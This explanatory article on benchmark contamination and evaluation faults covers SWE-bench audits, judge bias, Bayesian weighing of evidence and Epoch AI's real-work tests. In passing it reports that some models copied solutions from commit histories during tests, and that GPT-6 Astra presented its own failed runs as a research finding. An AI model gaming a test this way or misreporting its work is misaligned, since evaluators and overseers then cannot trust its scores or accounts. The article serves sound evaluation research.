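OpenAI also checked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had it prompt three models for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

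The published examples vary in strength. Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the exact change to the code, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 recalled the condition that one fix had added, but put it in the wrong place, and its prompt had already quoted part of the description. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but these were lines that the fix deleted, so any model attempting the task would see them in the original code. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled. The examples are good evidence that models had seen some of the material, but they can't show how much this raised the models' scores.

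### How the two errors combine

Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because exposure helps most where the tests require something the description leaves out. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and the model decided to include it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A better programmer who hadn't seen Django's release notes would probably have failed the tests.

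GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. Exposure may not explain all of those points. A model can sometimes guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the engineers may have overestimated how hard some tasks were.

The errors can interact. In an invented example, two equally able models attempt 420 sound tasks and 80 faulty ones, but only the second model has seen the fixes.

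| | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 336 of 420 (80.0%) | 0 of 80 | 67.2% |
| Exposed model | 344 of 420 (81.9%) | 32 of 80 | 75.2% |

Exposure raises the score by 8 points, and 6.4 of those come from the faulty tasks. If 80% is the right figure for both models, the contaminated score is closer to it than the clean one. Removing the faulty tasks would fix most of both errors. New tasks written the same way, with the same proportion of bad tests, would reveal the 8-point exposure effect, but both models would score 67%, which is much too low.

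### What happened to the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose design addresses both problems. Scale AI, which created it, says that experts add missing requirements to vague issues, and that the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences should deter companies from training on the code. When OpenAI asked models the same kind of questions about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

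In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so they would have missed any faults there.

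This audit also found tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. The earlier audit had examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding lenient tests.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is higher than the audit would suggest. By the engineers' count, 75.3% of the tasks either weren't judged broken or were mainly too lenient. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 5% of the benchmark, or about 37 tasks, where the main fault was an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. Good guesses and earlier exposure to the tasks could each explain these passes.

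A third explanation is that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. The model finds the answer during the test, so this isn't contamination of the training data. A recall test won't detect it, and new tasks built in the same way would have the same leak. Evaluators can catch it by reading transcripts of successful runs, and prevent it by removing later commits from the model's copy of the code.

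### Varying two causes together

When two causes are plausible, testing every combination shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. Changing one at a time doesn't show this, because the other stays fixed. In this invented example, a company compares its model with a rival's, using old and new items and two judges. The table gives the share of comparisons the company's model wins.

| | Judge from the model's own family | Judge from another family |
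|---|---|---|
| Old items | 62% | 55% |
| New items | 58% | 51% |

Moving from old to new items lowers the win rate by 4 points with either judge, and changing the judge lowers it by 7 points on either set of items. Together, the two changes account for the whole 11-point drop from 62% to 51%. The models need to answer each item only once because both judges grade the same saved answers.

The calculation gives the effects of item age and choice of judge. Reading them as the effects of contamination and family preference requires further assumptions:

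1. The new items suit both models as well as the old ones did. If they cover topics on which the rival is stronger, the win rate will fall without any contamination.
2. The rival gained nothing from the old items. If both models had seen them, the 4 points would measure only how much more the company's model gained.
3. The second judge is neutral between the two models. If it leans towards the rival, 7 points is too high an estimate of family preference. If both judges favour long answers and the company's model writes them, even the 51% is too high.
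4. Nothing else changed between the four conditions, including the prompts, the answer order and the rules for ties.

The company can be fairly confident that the judge affects the score, but not that the age of the items does. The old and new sets contain different items, so their scores can't be paired. With 500 items in each set, the 95% interval for the 4-point drop under the first judge runs from about −2 to 10 points. The company would need about 1,200 items in each set to narrow that interval enough to exclude zero. The judges graded the same answers, so their verdicts can be paired. If they disagree on 15% of the 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the 7-point judge effect runs from 4.6 to 9.4 points.

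### When one cause changes the effect of another

The two judges in the example differ by 7 points on both old and new items. If the gap between them depended on the items, the causes would interact:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{judge gap on old items}) - (\text{judge gap on new items})$$

Suppose the win rate on new items with the family judge had been 52% instead of 58%. The judge gap would still be 7 points on old items but only 1 point on new ones, giving an interaction of 6 points. Old items alone would add 4 points to the 51% in the bottom right of the table, the family judge alone would add 1, and the two together would add 11. Six of those 11 points appear only when both are present, so assigning them to either cause would be arbitrary.

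One possible reason is that the model and the judge trained on the same leaked answers. The model repeats a memorised answer, and the judge scores it higher because the judge has memorised it too. Replacing either the items or the judge would then remove most of the inflation. To test this, the company could have people grade the answers to old items on which the judges disagree, then check whether the judge from the model's own family favours answers that match the published reference even when they are wrong.

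Interactions are hard to measure. With 500 items in each set, the interval around the 6-point interaction runs from about 1 to 11 points. In the original example, where the estimated interaction was zero, it would run from about −5 to 5 points, so equal gaps don't prove that the causes act independently.

In Singh's exposure experiment, Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL tasks but less on Python tasks. This is a much clearer interaction, although the experiment's settings varied too. An evaluator who measures a contamination effect on one model and subtracts it from another model's score assumes there is no such interaction.

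Adding a third possible cause doubles the number of combinations to test from four to eight. If the third cause is evaluation awareness, the models also have to answer a realistic version of every item. With a limited budget, testing two likely causes with enough items to detect an effect is better than testing four with too few.

### Weighing imperfect tests

Sometimes an evaluator can't vary the causes and has only the results of separate tests, which may conflict. The evaluator can combine them with Bayes' rule, weighting each result by how much more often it occurs when the suspected cause is present than when it is absent.

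Suppose that 30% of suspicious scores like this one come from contaminated models. A clear drop on new items occurs in 70% of contaminated cases and 15% of clean ones. A recall test finds nothing in 60% of contaminated cases and 98% of clean ones. All these rates are invented. Out of 1,000 such cases:

| | Contaminated | Clean | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 300 | 700 | 30% |
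| Score drops on new items | 210 | 105 | 67% |
| Score drops, and the recall test finds nothing | 126 | 103 | 55% |

The clean result on the recall test lowers the probability of contamination by only 12 points, from 67% to 55%, because the test misses most contaminated models. A positive result would have raised it to 98%, because contaminated models test positive 20 times as often as clean ones (40% against 2%).

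The same calculation is quicker with odds, meaning the probability that the model is contaminated divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{contaminated})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{clean})}$$

The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The drop multiplies them by 0.70/0.15, or 4.67, which gives 2.0. The clean recall test multiplies them by 0.60/0.98, or 0.61, which brings them to 1.22, a probability of 55%.

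The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same two results, an evaluator who started at 10% would finish at 24%, and one who started at 60% would finish at 81%. There is rarely a good source for the starting number. It should be higher if the benchmark was public long before the model's training data was collected, and lower if the developer has published a thorough search of that data. A report can avoid depending on one guess by stating how much the combined evidence changes the odds. Here the two results multiply them by about 2.9, and readers can apply that factor to their own starting odds.

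The rates are uncertain too. They should come from trials that use the same test settings on models whose exposure is known, since a recall test's false-positive rate depends on how much of each item the test shows the model. They should also match the kind of leak the evaluator suspects. If the model could only have seen paraphrases, a recall test might find nothing in 95% of contaminated cases. A clean result would lower the probability of contamination only from 67% to 66%.

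Multiplying results also assumes that they are independent once we know whether the model is contaminated. Two recall tests with slightly different prompts are not independent, because whatever hides the evidence from one will usually hide it from the other. Treating a second clean recall test as independent would lower the probability of contamination to 43%, although the evaluator had learned almost nothing new. It is safer to treat several similar tests as one.

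The remaining 45% is the probability that the model is clean, not that the judge is biased or the new items are harder. Contamination can occur alongside any other cause, so the probabilities of the causes need not add up to 100%. The 55% is also only the probability of exposure and doesn't measure how much exposure affected the score.

### When the benchmark measures something else

A model can score well on a benchmark and do badly at real work even if the evaluation has none of these faults. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, and also tests them on tasks its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The six included the two highest-ranked models on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and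 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their index scores were about the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. An employee who submitted the same work would have had it rejected or sent back.

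Contamination could explain part of the gap by inflating the benchmark scores, but the four causes don't explain the mistakes themselves very well. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An evaluator should look for this kind of harness fault first. Recognising a test seems unlikely to make a model overlook such a fault, and AI judge bias doesn't apply because people graded the work.

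A simpler explanation is that the benchmarks and the work tasks require different abilities. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. A single overall score can hide such differences even among benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone, with 167 to 164.

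Some of the gap also arises because the two measures compare models with different things. The index ranks models against each other, while the work test compares them with a fixed human standard. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, but a model can set a record without being good enough to replace an employee.

The work test is also limited because it is small and reflects one organisation's tasks and tastes. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (an invented figure). The 95% interval for the 17-point gap would then run from about 0 to 34. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated,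 but it means that comparing average scores across rounds can understate progress.

An evaluator can separate exposure to the benchmark's items from a difference between the abilities it tests and those the real work requires by giving the model new tasks in the benchmark's format and new tasks taken from the work. If the model scores as well on the new benchmark-style tasks as on the original benchmark but does badly on the work tasks, exposure to the original items is probably not the main problem. The benchmark may accurately measure performance on its own kind of task without predicting performance on the work.

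### What to report beside a score

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. For coding benchmarks, this means publishing audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

To keep the second score fair, auditors should choose which tasks to review without regard to the results of the models being compared, or review a random sample of passes along with the failures. They should report how they chose the tasks and include the scores on the full set.

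When an evaluator has found the cause, the report should include:

1. The original score and the corrected one, each with the number of items and a confidence interval.
2. The size of each effect, and the comparison used to measure it.
3. The assumptions behind the correction, and any sign of an interaction.
4. The tests that found nothing, with the smallest effect each could have detected.

For the invented comparison with the rival, a short version might read: "Our model won 62% of comparisons on the published items with a judge from its own family. On 500 new items with an outside judge, it won 51% (95% interval 47% to 55%). Changing the judge accounts for about 7 points of the drop and changing the items for about 4, though the 4 points could be due to chance. We have not ruled out that both judges prefer long answers." From this, a reader can tell that the company no longer has good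 evidence that its model is better.

When the cause is still unknown, the evaluator should give the measurement least affected by the possible causes as the main result, with the original score beside it. For example, a score on new items is useful even if no one can prove that the model saw the old ones. The report should list the causes that remain plausible, the evidence for and against each, and the test that would best separate them. If it gives a probability, it should also give the starting estimate. In the example above, "55% likely to be contaminated, or 24% to 81% depending on the starting estimate" is more accurate than either "contaminated" or "no contamination found".

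Publishing an audit trail can also cause another leak, because a list of faulty items with their correct answers is the kind of page developers collect for training. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and including canary strings, unique markers that let developers find and filter out the text. The same precautions make sense for the audit. Evaluators can publish the counts, the methods and a few retired examples, and share the full list only with people who need to check it.
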